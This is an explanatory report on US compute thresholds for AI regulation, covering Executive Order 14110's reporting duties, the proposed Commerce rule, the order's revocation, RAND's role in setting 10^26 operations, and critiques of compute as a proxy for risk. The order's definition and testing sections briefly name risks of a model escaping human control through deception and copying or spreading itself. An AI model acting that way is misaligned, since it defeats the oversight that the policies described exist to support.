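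The evidence needed to justify a threshold depends on what happens to a developer who crosses it. If the developer only has to send the government a report, a mistake means some unnecessary paperwork, and a rough connection between compute and danger may be enough. A license is much harder to justify on the same evidence, because a regulator could delay or refuse a harmless project. Fist and colleagues partly addressed this problem by combining the threshold with separate tests of each model. Anderljung and colleagues warned that governments could abuse licensing and that it could concentrate power in the companies that received licenses.

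Licensing also makes excludability matter again, since a regulator that refuses a license needs some way to stop the training run. Cloud companies could cut off a customer, which is one reason Egan and Heim saw them as a natural checkpoint for future AI rules. In 2024 Heim and colleagues still gave feasibility as a main reason to govern compute. Feasibility is a good reason to choose compute over data or algorithms once a government has decided to regulate, but governing compute is just as feasible when the models are harmless.

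*The Closing Window* (2026) still calls for visibility into AI development at home, but proposes that developers report their models' capabilities, safety incidents and stocks of hardware. Ideally, governments would use benchmarks to track dangerous abilities directly. The paper acknowledges that existing benchmarks often miss important abilities, so regulators still have some need for an indirect measure.

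## What did the 2023 executive order require, and what became of it?

Executive Order 14110 used compute to give the government visibility into domestic AI development. Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to require companies to report on very large models and computing clusters, and it set numerical thresholds for both. The order did not require companies to get permission to train a model. President Donald Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term, just under 15 months after it was issued. Commerce had proposed a permanent reporting rule by then but had not completed it.

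### Which models and clusters counted

The order's legal term for the models it was concerned with was "dual-use foundation model". Section 3(k) defines it, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws, has the full wording. A dual-use foundation model:

- learns from broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which the data supply their own answers (the next word of a text, for example);
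- has at least tens of billions of parameters;
- is useful in a wide range of contexts;
- performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy, public health or safety.

The definition's three examples of such tasks were making it much easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws for cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from using these abilities.

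A developer can't know before training whether a model will meet the last condition. Section 4.2, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal, therefore set interim lines that a company could check in advance:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations;
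- any cluster in a single data center with a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second for AI training, and with its machines connected at more than 100 gigabits per second.

These thresholds applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined new technical conditions, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Commerce then had to update the conditions regularly. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained*, a newsletter article published the day after the signing, called the 10^26 threshold arbitrary but predicted that Commerce would replace it with something better.

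The order's compute thresholds don't fit perfectly with its definition of a dual-use foundation model. The thresholds apply to "any model", but the information companies had to hand over concerned dual-use foundation models. In *The AI Executive Order*, the law firm Morrison Foerster noted this mismatch and suggested that any model over a threshold probably counted automatically as a dual-use foundation model. That reading works for large language models but less well for biological ones. A biological model with 5 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens would take about 10^23 operations, roughly the biological threshold, but would fall short of the "tens of billions of parameters" in the definition. Its data might not be "broad" either, as the definition requires.

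The rules also left a gap for models whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to use. They seemed to assume that one company trains a model, tests it and keeps it. Understanding AI asked whether someone who modifies a published model would have to test it again. If so, small companies could face a heavy burden. If not, a malicious user could avoid the requirements by starting from someone else's model. No published model was large enough in 2023 for this to matter.

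### What companies had to report

A company that was developing a potential dual-use foundation model, or that had shown an intent to develop one, had to give the government information on an ongoing basis about:

- its current and planned training, including how it protected the training process from hackers and physical attack;
- who owned and held the model's weights (another word for its parameters), and how the company protected them from theft;
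- how the model performed in red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or do harm, and what the company had done to make it safer.

Companies, individuals and other organizations that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power, whether or not they trained models themselves.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, had 270 days to write guidance on red-team testing. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had carried out on four subjects: help with biological weapons, discovery of software flaws, use of software to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility of a model copying or spreading itself.

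At least for the period before the guidance, the order required a company to disclose red-team tests "that the company has conducted", but did not require it to run any. Understanding AI described the order as making developers carry out the tests. A company that had run no tests on biological weapons had no results to send, so developers with a careful testing program would have had more to disclose than careless ones.

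Section 4.2 did not allow Commerce to delay a training run, block a model's release, or order changes to a model. In January 2024 the Secretary of Commerce, Gina Raimondo, described the requirement at Stanford University's Hoover Institution without saying what the government might do with the information. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*, a news report on her remarks, also listed the ownership of training data among the things companies had to disclose. The order covered the ownership of model weights but did not mention who owned the data.

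### How many chips and how many days

The threshold of 10^26 operations is about 318 times the compute used to train GPT-3. Its margin over GPT-4 is less certain. The usual estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, but the news report on Raimondo's remarks cited a congressional analysis that placed the threshold only slightly above GPT-4.

To see what a run of this size involves, take a chip that performs 10^15 operations per second, about the speed of an Nvidia H100:

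10^26 ÷ 10^15 = 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 28 million chip-hours.

A developer with 25,000 of these chips would need 46 days if every chip ran at peak speed the whole time. At a realistic 30 to 40 percent of peak, the run would take about four to five months.

| Share of peak speed | Days on 25,000 chips | Days on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 46 | 12 |
| 40% | 116 | 29 |
| 30% | 154 | 39 |

A reportable run therefore took roughly four or five months on 25,000 chips. A cluster of that size has a peak speed of 2.5 × 10^19 operations per second, a quarter of the cluster threshold, so its owner would have had to report the model but not the machines. Even 8,000 chips could reach 10^26 operations in a year at 40 percent of peak. The cluster threshold covered companies that could train such a model in about a month, and it would have given the government no warning about a developer training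 more slowly on less hardware. The duty to report planned training could cover that developer, provided that it complied.

The cluster threshold is harder to convert into a number of chips, because a chip's peak speed depends on what it is calculating. Morrison Foerster put the threshold at around 50,000 H100s, using a speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Sastry and colleagues used 990 trillion for the same chip, which gives about 101,000. Nvidia's higher speed figure assumes sparsity, meaning that many of the numbers are zero and the chip can skip those multiplications. Training a large model rarely benefits from this, so 101,000 is the more realistic count.

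The order did not specify the length of the numbers, which also matters because an H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

| Length of the numbers | H100s needed, without sparsity | H100s needed, with sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 101,000 | 50,500 |
| 8 bits | 50,500 | 25,300 |

The same sentence in the order could thus mean 25,000 chips or 100,000. A company with 100,000 H100s would have been 1 percent below the line on the strictest count and at almost four times the line on the loosest. The export controls avoid part of this problem by giving more weight to operations on longer numbers, a method Fist and colleagues borrowed for their proposed threshold in "bit operations." The order counted every operation equally, so a developer who switched to shorter numbers could do a run of the same official size in less time.

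Morrison Foerster expected some companies to build models and clusters just below the order's reporting thresholds, much as Nvidia had designed chips that, for a time, fell just below the export limits.

### The Defense Production Act

A president needs authority from the Constitution or Congress to impose a duty on private companies by executive order. Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, after the Korean War began, and has renewed 53 times. The act is best known for letting presidents direct what companies make. Trump used it in 2020 to get masks and ventilators, and Biden used it in 2022 to speed up production of baby formula.

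Section 4.2 relied on a different part of the Act, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when he needs it to administer the law. This power expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that also runs the chip export controls, regularly uses it to survey industries on topics such as finances, employment and supply chains.

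BIS explained how AI fits this purpose when it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). Its argument runs as follows:

1. Makers of aircraft, missile launchers, satellites and cybersecurity software already use AI, and dual-use foundation models could improve these products further.
2. The government must make sure that such models are available to defense companies, so it needs to know who is building them and who has enough hardware to do so.
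3. An unreliable or hacked model could cause deadly accidents in military equipment, so the government also needs test results and details of each company's security.
4. Adversaries may use similar models to develop weapons, so the government needs to know about dangerous abilities in order to decide whether to invest in defenses.

Lawyers and commentators questioned the order's legal basis from the start. Understanding AI said it was not obvious that the invention of large language models was the kind of emergency the Act was meant for, and noted that Biden was bypassing a Congress that was not close to passing its own law. Morrison Foerster asked whether the disclosures fell within the Act's definition of national defense, which covers military and energy production, homeland security, critical infrastructure and directly related activities.

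The worry about emergencies is weaker against a request for information than against an order to manufacture something, because the passage BIS relied on refers to industry studies and not to a crisis. The question of scope is more serious. Counting the companies that can build large models is an ordinary industrial survey, but asking whether an unreleased commercial model can copy itself looks more like safety regulation. BIS could justify that question only through the fourth step, which would also support demands for information from the makers of almost any dangerous technology. The reporting was also permanent, unlike a typical industry study.

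### Cloud providers and foreign customers

The duties for cloud companies had a separate legal basis, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives a president special powers during a declared emergency that comes from abroad. On the day he signed the order, Biden notified Congress that he was acting under this law (White House, 2023). The emergency was foreign hacking. President Barack Obama had declared it in April 2015, and a January 2021 order had already used it as grounds for identity checks on cloud customers.

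Biden's order told Commerce to propose two sets of regulations. The first, due within 90 days, would require American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with malicious hacking, giving at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to pass on the same information. The second, due within 180 days, would require those resellers to verify their customers' identities and keep records of their names, addresses, payment details, phone numbers and the IP addresses they logged in from.

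The order's requirement for cloud providers was narrower than Egan and Heim's know-your-customer scheme because it covered only foreign customers. An American developer renting chips would have had to report on itself under the other part of section 4.2, but its cloud provider would not have had to confirm the report.

The interim test for foreign customers also had a gap, because it covered a model only if its training passed both the 10^26 threshold and the cluster threshold. A foreign customer who rented 25,000 chips for four months could pass the first without coming close to the second, and the cloud company would not have had to report it. Commerce could have closed the gap by setting its own conditions. It published a draft rule in January 2024, but the duties would have applied only once the rule was final.

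### From the first survey to a proposed rule

Commerce had until 28 January 2024 to begin collecting reports from developers. Two days before the deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), a fact sheet dated 29 January, described developers as already required to share this information and to report large clusters. Raimondo said at Stanford that companies would have to report every time they trained a new large language model, but the order covered only models above its compute thresholds.

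By September 2024 major AI developers and compute providers had submitted their first answers, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. The Bureau of Industry and Security called this first round a pilot survey. The Defense Production Act keeps the answers confidential unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defense. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the reports contained anything new to the government.

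On 11 September 2024 BIS proposed a rule to make the reporting regular. It kept the main threshold but changed many of the details.

| | Interim conditions in the order | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Model line | any model trained with more than 10^26 operations | any training run of more than 10^26 operations |
| Biological models | more than 10^23 operations | left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | more than 10^20, without sparsity |
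| Cluster network | more than 100 gigabits per second | more than 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster location | one data center | no condition |
| Multiplying and adding in one step | not addressed | counts as two operations |
| Timing | ongoing | every quarter |

Several of these changes settled questions that the order had left open. Excluding sparsity doubled the number of H100s that a company could own before reporting. The rule did not specify the numerical precision, so a company could still argue about whether to use 16-bit or 8-bit speeds. Dropping the single-building condition brought in clusters spread across several sites, which the order would have missed however fast the links between them, but raising the required network speed left out clusters with slower connections.

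BIS also defined training to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the main run. But the threshold applied to a single "training run", and the proposal did not specify whether a main run of 8 × 10^25 operations followed by 3 × 10^25 of further training counted as one run above the threshold or two runs below it.

Each quarter, a company would have had to email BIS about any reportable activity that was under way or planned for the six months after the notice was due. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up. After a report, a company with nothing new to add would have had to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

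BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds, all of them large technology companies, and that complying with the rule would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's time. This is trivial compared with the cost of a run of 10^26 operations. Industry objected mostly to the timing. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and internet companies, asked for reports once or twice a year instead of every quarter, and for 60 days to answer follow-up questions. It also wanted companies with no new developments to be able to confirm that their work was continuing without filing the details again.

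Commerce took comments on the proposed rule until 11 October. A copy of AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) collected in mid-November, two months before the change of president, still listed the rule as a proposal.

### Revocation

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, which canceled a long list of Biden's orders. The White House (2025) reported the revocation to Congress in March, as the emergency laws required. Three days after the revocation, Trump signed an order on American leadership in AI. Section 5 of that order, as published on GovInfo, required his advisers to review every regulation and other action that agencies had taken under Biden's order and identify anything that conflicted with the new policy. National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation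 Remains Uncertain*, written soon afterwards, noted that the full effect was still unclear.

The revocation removed Commerce's instruction to collect the reports, and with it the 10^26 threshold. It left in place the Defense Production Act and the 2012 order through which Commerce held the power to survey industry, so a later administration could send out a similar survey without a new law, although it would face the same doubts about scope. The reporting system was easy to end because it rested on an executive order, which Biden could issue in a single day without Congress and Trump could revoke in the same way.

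Trump's policy later moved partway back toward oversight. In 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, which the Congressional Research Service describes as expanding voluntary oversight of advanced models without formal licensing. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* called the reviews under the order "nominally voluntary" because the White House was also asking OpenAI to limit who could use its next model.

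### Whether any model crossed the line

Some online summaries of Biden's order claim that no model crossed 10^26 operations while the order was in force, which seems right for models that companies had released. Understanding AI knew of none above this threshold in October 2023. In September 2024, BIS wrote that the threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use", citing Epoch AI's April list of large models.

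The claim is probably wrong about training, however. Epoch AI later estimated that training Grok-3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took several times 10^26 operations. xAI released Grok-3 in mid-February 2025, four weeks after the revocation, but Musk had announced in early January that its pretraining was complete. A run of 4 × 10^26 operations would keep 100,000 chips busy for almost four months at 40 percent of peak speed, so most of the work must have happened before Trump took office. xAI did not publish a total, but Epoch AI's estimate would have to be several times too high for the run to have stayed below the threshold.

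The order required companies to report training runs that were planned or under way, not just finished runs or released models, so a company preparing in 2024 for a run of this size already had information to report. Companies' answers are confidential, and the public doesn't know whether xAI reported Grok-3 or what Commerce learned about it.

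## How far did think-tank analysis shape the order's thresholds?

Four months before Biden signed the order, the president of RAND told a House committee that companies should have to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. RAND says its staff also made recommendations to the White House for parts of the order. RAND therefore probably influenced the number in section 4.2. But the public doesn't know who chose it, and officials gave a reason for it that they could have reached without a think tank's help.

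### RAND's testimony in 2023

Jason Matheny, RAND's president, testified about AI in March, April and June 2023. On 8 March, in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023), he suggested that the government consider tracking where high-performance computing hardware goes and what people use it for, because someone could steal or subvert the hardware. He named no law, and he did not put numbers on the proposal until April. He changed one of the numbers in June.

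On 19 April 2023, Matheny set out his ideas much more fully in *Artificial Intelligence*, his testimony to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee. He proposed using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. His suggested thresholds were 1,000 AI chips for clusters, 10^27 "bit operations" for training runs and 100 billion parameters for models. He presented domestic reporting, strong export controls and licenses for chips that could be slowed down remotely as parts of one policy to keep advanced AI away from bad actors.

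The threshold of 10^26 operations for training runs appeared on 22 June, when Matheny (2023), in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, made almost the same request to the House science committee. He kept the same chip and parameter figures but left out the Defense Production Act, perhaps because this committee dealt with science policy and not defense.

The new figure, 10^26 operations, was close to the old one, 10^27 bit operations. For a model trained entirely with 16-bit numbers, 10^26 operations equal 1.6 × 10^27 bit operations, so the change raised the threshold by 60 percent, while for one trained with 8-bit numbers it lowered the threshold by 20 percent. The change looks more like a simplification than a new estimate of where danger begins. Matheny offered all the figures as examples and didn't explain them on either occasion.

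In September, a RAND colleague, senior information scientist Jeff Alstott, came closer to an explanation in written testimony to a Senate subcommittee on emerging threats. *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) described 10^26 operations as "several times larger than any AI system made before". It also raised the suggested threshold for clusters from 1,000 chips to 10,000.

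According to the hearing record, the U.S. Senate's *Advanced Technology* (2023), Alstott left out the figure when he spoke and referred only to models several times larger than any existing one. Senator Mitt Romney, the subcommittee's senior Republican, told the three witnesses that he understood about half of their recommendations. He had heard the idea of tracking powerful chips but didn't know whether it was realistic, and he thought senators were unlikely to draft a bill with such detailed safeguards.

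The other two witnesses did not propose a compute threshold in their opening statements. Dewey Murdick, who ran CSET, wanted the government to collect mandatory and voluntary reports of harm from AI and to consider new oversight bodies. Gregory Allen, by then at CSIS, talked about how cheap drones, gene editing and forged media had become. CSET had already published doubts about compute as a general policy tool. The case for a reporting threshold therefore came from individuals, mainly at RAND and CNAS, rather than from a consensus among Washington think tanks.

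Others were working on similar ideas that year, but the best-known proposals before June, including those from Shavit and OpenAI's leaders, didn't specify the size of the limit. Anderljung and colleagues offer 10^26 as an example in a paper that first appeared in July, with a later version dated 7 November, after the order. Matheny's June testimony predates both. The date alone doesn't show that RAND invented the figure, because someone may have published it earlier and people who work on the same subject share drafts.

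### RAND's proposals beside the order

The testimony and the order both cover clusters and training runs, and both state the training threshold in total operations, but they differ on many of the details.

| Subject | Matheny, April | Matheny, June | Alstott, September | Order, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | none named | none named | Defense Production Act |
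| Training run | over 10^27 bit operations | over 10^26 operations | over 10^26 operations | over 10^26 operations |
| Cluster | over 1,000 AI chips | over 1,000 AI chips | over 10,000 advanced AI chips | 10^20 operations per second, with fast links, in one data center |
| Model size | over 100 billion parameters | over 100 billion parameters | no figure | at least tens of billions, in the definition only |
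| Biological models | no separate line | no separate line | no separate line | over 10^23 operations |
| Testing | research on evaluation methods | risk assessment before training, red-teaming before release | independent assessment, with power to hold a model back | report the results of the company's own tests |
| Protection from theft | terms in Defense Department contracts | terms in federal contracts | security duties above 10^26 operations | report the measures taken |
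| Cloud customers | identity checks through Defense Department contracts | identity checks through federal contracts | identity checks for very large computations | reports on foreign customers |

The order's legal basis may be better evidence of think-tank influence than its threshold. Officials could easily have reached a round number independently, but using the Defense Production Act of 1950 to collect information about AI models is a less obvious idea, and Matheny had proposed it six months before the order. However, the Commerce Department already used the act to survey industries, so its own lawyers could have suggested this use.

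The cluster lines point the other way. An H100 chip has a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations per second, so 1,000 of them reach roughly 10^18, which is 1 percent of the order's line. Alstott's 10,000 chips reach 10 percent. At 40 percent of peak speed, the time needed for a run of 10^26 operations is

10^26 ÷ (1,000 × 0.4 × 990 × 10^12) ≈ 2.5 × 10^8 seconds,

or about eight years on 1,000 chips and ten months on 10,000. Matheny's cluster line would therefore have covered many machines that could never practically have trained a reportable model. The order's line covered only machines that could do it in about a month. Whoever wrote the cluster clause did not copy it from the testimony.

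The order didn't adopt Matheny's parameter threshold as a separate trigger either. That threshold would have covered GPT-3, a three-year-old model with 175 billion parameters, but not Chinchilla, which had 70 billion and did better on most tests. The order sets a lower compute threshold for biological models that does not appear in any of RAND's testimony, even though Alstott spent much of his on the danger of engineered pandemics. His proposals on pandemics concerned companies that sell synthetic DNA, and he gave no figure for models trained on biological data.

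The biggest difference is what happens to a company that crosses the threshold. Alstott compared his independent assessment to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches and said an unsafe model could be held back until its developer fixed it, but Section 4.2 gave the government no power to hold a model back.

### From think tanks to the White House

Matheny and several other people who had written about compute had also worked in the Biden administration. Matheny held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). During that time he brought in Buchanan, who ran CSET's work on cybersecurity and AI. Buchanan came under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal agencies borrow people from universities and similar institutions.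 Georgetown kept paying his salary and the government reimbursed it monthly. The newspaper learned this from personnel records obtained through a freedom of information request.

Alstott had also worked on technology policy at the White House before joining RAND. Saif Khan, who co-wrote CSET's 2020 report on AI chips, was in the small group that pushed for chip controls from 2021, Buchanan told ChinaTalk. Buchanan said he and others had "worked out" the theory in 2019 and 2020, long before they could get the government to act on it.

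Some of the same people wrote the analysis and then worked on the policy, which is strong evidence that think tanks influenced the October 2022 export controls. It is weaker evidence that they influenced the 2023 threshold, because Matheny had left the White House 16 months before Biden signed the order. Any influence he had on its text came from outside the White House.

Buchanan was still at the White House. He later worked with the chief of staff's office, where he had more control over domestic policy, and he described looking for things to do on AI in 2023. One result was a government competition to use AI to find and fix software flaws. He was well placed to argue for compute as the measure in the order, and his earlier writing makes it likely that he would have favored it, but that is an inference from his views and his job. In the interview, recorded in late 2025, his comments on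 compute policy mainly concern the chip controls. The interview is also a former official's account of a policy he is proud of.

His comments on the chip controls show that someone could be right about the importance of compute and still choose the wrong technical test for it. He said that if he could do it again, the 2022 rules would have used the measure the government adopted only in 2023, which accounted for a chip's computing performance relative to its area. He still thought the underlying idea had held up well.

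### The dispute over RAND's drafting

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in the order. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, described the report in a letter to Matheny dated 13 September 2024, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. According to the letter, there were three accounts of what RAND had done:

- Matheny said, days before Biden signed the order, that RAND had helped the White House draft it.
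- A RAND spokesperson later described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions.
- Politico reported that a senior information scientist and other RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4.

The scientist in Politico's report had the same job title as Alstott, although Cruz didn't name him in that passage. RAND has also said that Matheny himself had no role in writing the order, which is consistent with his statement that RAND helped.

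The accounts agree that RAND contributed but differ on how much. This may be partly a difference in wording, since a recommendation can take the form of a draft clause. None of the accounts explains whether RAND wrote the 10^26 clause or whether officials changed the figure. Even if RAND drafted much of section 4, that would not settle the question, because the section also covers topics such as test standards and cybersecurity.

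Cruz went further, and overstated the match, when he wrote that the order captured all six recommendations a RAND official (Alstott) had made to Congress. Alstott wanted large clusters to have adequate cybersecurity and developers to follow security procedures, but section 4.2 only required companies to report what they were doing. The section also lacked the independent assessment he had asked for, which would have had the power to hold models back.

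In his letter, Cruz also connected RAND's role to a broader accusation that the administration was using AI rules to censor speech. That accusation has no bearing on the thresholds, which are based on operation counts and machine speed. More usefully, he asked RAND to respond by 27 September 2024 with a detailed account of its work on the order and the names of everyone who had worked on it or advised the government about it.

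### The charge of donor influence

The dispute over RAND was part of a larger one about who funded AI policy work in Washington. Two weeks before the order, Lazzaro (2023) described a Politico investigation into Open Philanthropy, a foundation that paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics thought the foundation was steering policy in favor of AI companies it had ties to.

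Open Philanthropy gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of the center's funding, the Washington Examiner reported. In 2023 it gave RAND $16 million for work on potential risks from advanced AI, according to Cruz's letter. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's $124 million first funding round in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan joined the administration.

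Cruz noted that Matheny was one of five members of the trust that oversees Anthropic and sat on the board of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which uses Open Philanthropy's money to place AI specialists in agencies and think tanks. Tasha McCauley, an adjunct at RAND, was on OpenAI's board until November 2023.

Cruz's argument that the order would protect powerful, established companies doesn't fit section 4.2 well. The worry is reasonable for licensing, which can keep new competitors out, but the section's reporting duty applied only to developers near or above the threshold, including Anthropic and OpenAI, so smaller rivals could ignore it. BIS later expected the reports to take each company a few hundred hours a year. A company seeking an advantage over its competitors would have wanted something closer to Alstott's assessments, which the White House did not adopt.

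Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had broken no law or ethics rule, that he had taken direction only from Biden and his senior aides, and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. Anthropic did benefit from some of his work, since the company urged the Trump administration in 2025 to keep the chip controls. But Buchanan had already argued for restricting chips in the summer of 2020, before Moskovitz's investment in early 2021. He disclosed in the ChinaTalk interview that he now advises Anthropic and other companies, which is a reason for some caution about his account.

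Donors may also have influenced policy without giving anyone instructions. They often support people who already agree with them, and the money gives those people more time to write, testify and take government jobs than others have. The newspaper raised this possibility too. It fits the evidence better than direct instruction does, because CSET and RAND could afford specialists in compute when few other organizations had any. It would also explain how compute came to seem an obvious thing to measure by 2023. But an idea can be right even if funding helped to spread it, and the grants don't show how the order's drafters chose a particular number.

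In 2025 Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The foundation changed its name to Coefficient Giving that November.

### Could officials have reached 10^26 without RAND?

The White House had sources of ideas besides think tanks. *White House Moves to Regulate AI* describes six months of consultation with AI specialists and other interested groups before the order. AI companies had also joined the public discussion of thresholds, and the Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists both scholars and AI laboratories among the supporters of a compute threshold. The institute calls the order the first "living example" of one, so officials had no existing law to copy a training limit from.

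In July 2023 seven of the companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, also voluntarily agreed with the White House to test new models before release, share information about risks and protect unreleased model weights. The commitments about particular models applied only to those more powerful than any then available, which excluded models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. The order made reporting on some of these subjects mandatory, and Scientific American's *Biden’s Executive Order on AI Is a Good Start* described it as going beyond the voluntary agreements.

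The commitments gave no compute figure, but a mandatory rule needed a test that companies could apply before training. An official who wanted to keep the commitments' scope could have turned "more powerful than current models" into "trained with more compute than current models" and then looked for a suitable number.

Officials also described the threshold as one that existing models would not reach. Scharre, who attended a White House briefing, recalled an official saying that it would miss current models but probably catch the next generation of leading ones, according to a TIME report quoted by CNAS (2023). CIO Dive quoted a senior official whose "understanding" was that the threshold would not catch any system then on the market. The second official was less definite about how the number was chosen, and both comments came after the White House had settled on it.

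Their explanation almost determines the answer if the number also has to be a power of ten. The usual estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10^25 operations, so a line of 10^25 would have caught it. A line of 10^26 is five times higher and one of 10^27 is fifty times higher. Sevilla and colleagues had found that training compute was growing by 2.3 times a year for the largest models and 4.3 times for ordinary ones. At those rates, the time it would take to grow from GPT-4 to each line is:

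| Line | Multiple of GPT-4 | Years at 4.3 times a year | Years at 2.3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 0.5 | already passed | already passed |
| 10^26 | 5 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 10^27 | 50 | 2.7 | 4.7 |

10^26 was the only power of ten that was both above the models of 2023 and within reach of the next generation. Several people could have chosen it independently, so the match between RAND's testimony and the order is much weaker evidence of copying than it first appears. A less obvious shared number, such as 7 × 10^25, would have been much stronger evidence.

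The calculation also requires knowing how much compute GPT-4 had used, which OpenAI had not published. Understanding AI described the figure of about 2 × 10^25 operations as a rumor. The government may have had better information from the companies, or it may have relied on the same estimates as everyone else.

The official explanation doesn't rule out RAND's influence, however, because Alstott had given the same reason six weeks before the order. RAND's staff could have given the White House both the number and the reasoning, or picked up the reasoning from officials. The overlap between government and think-tank staff makes it hard to tell where an idea began.

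The Biden administration chose to set the line above existing models and not to restrict existing products, though this was not technically necessary. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes three options, using the figures of its time: 10^24 operations as below the frontier, 10^25 as at the frontier and 10^26 as above it. The lowest is the most cautious but may burden developers unnecessarily, while a line at the frontier can include models that are already dangerous. According to CIO Dive, a senior official said the White House had not considered restrictions such as taking publicly available systems off the market.

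The last changes to the order may have come very late. Fortune (2023) reported that Biden went through it with his aides on the Thursday before he signed it, in a meeting planned for 30 minutes that lasted 70. Drafts from before that meeting and agencies' comments on them would show when the 10^26 threshold first appeared and who proposed it. The Presidential Records Act generally keeps a former president's White House papers closed to public requests for five years after he leaves office, in Biden's case until January 2030.

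## Does more training compute mean more risk?

The White House set its 10^26 line above every existing model, so in 2023 nobody could check whether models over the line were dangerous. The case for watching them depended on a chain of reasoning:

1. More training compute produces a more capable general model.
2. A more capable general model is more likely to have dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon.
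3. A model with dangerous abilities is more likely to cause harm.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend thresholds but set out much the same chain and call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Compute can be only weakly correlated with harm even if each link in the chain is fairly strong. As an invented example, if the correlation across each of the three links were 0.8 and nothing else connected compute with harm, their correlation would be 0.8^3, or about 0.51.

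The fullest criticism, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, July 2024), called existing thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail. At the time, Sara Hooker led the research laboratory of Cohere, an AI company whose models are much smaller than the largest ones.

### From compute to general ability

Scaling experiments had given good evidence that extra compute improves a model when the method stays the same. Hooker accepted that scaling had worked and described it as the least risky way for a company to get better results. She objected that developers change their methods, so outsiders can infer less and less about what a model can do from its compute.

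Hooker's evidence came largely from comparisons of published models. Falcon, with 180 billion parameters, did worse than Llama 3 with 8 billion, and Aya 23 with 8 billion easily beat BLOOM with 176 billion. Hooker also tracked a public leaderboard that scores freely available models on a set of tests. In about two years, the average score of the best daily entries with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from 38.59 to 77.15 percent. Over the same period, more and more of the larger models scored below the best small one.

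These comparisons sort models by size, which is not the same as training compute. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, so even the 8-billion-parameter version took about

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 operations,

more than twice as much as GPT-3. Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10^24. Falcon therefore used about five times as much compute as the model that beat it, and had 22 times as many parameters. Hooker's example still works, but by a much smaller margin than the parameter counts imply. Leaderboard scores can also rise because test questions have found their way into the training data, a problem that Pistillo, Van Arsdale, Heim and Winter raise in their article for the Institute for Law & AI.

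Hooker gave several reasons for the improvement in small models. Developers had learned to remove duplicate and low-quality text, so a model could learn as much from less data. They also trained small models on text written by larger ones. Other gains came after the main training run, when developers taught a model to follow instructions, let it search documents or use tools, or had it write out its reasoning before answering. Some of these methods add little training compute, and others use extra compute only when someone runs the model.

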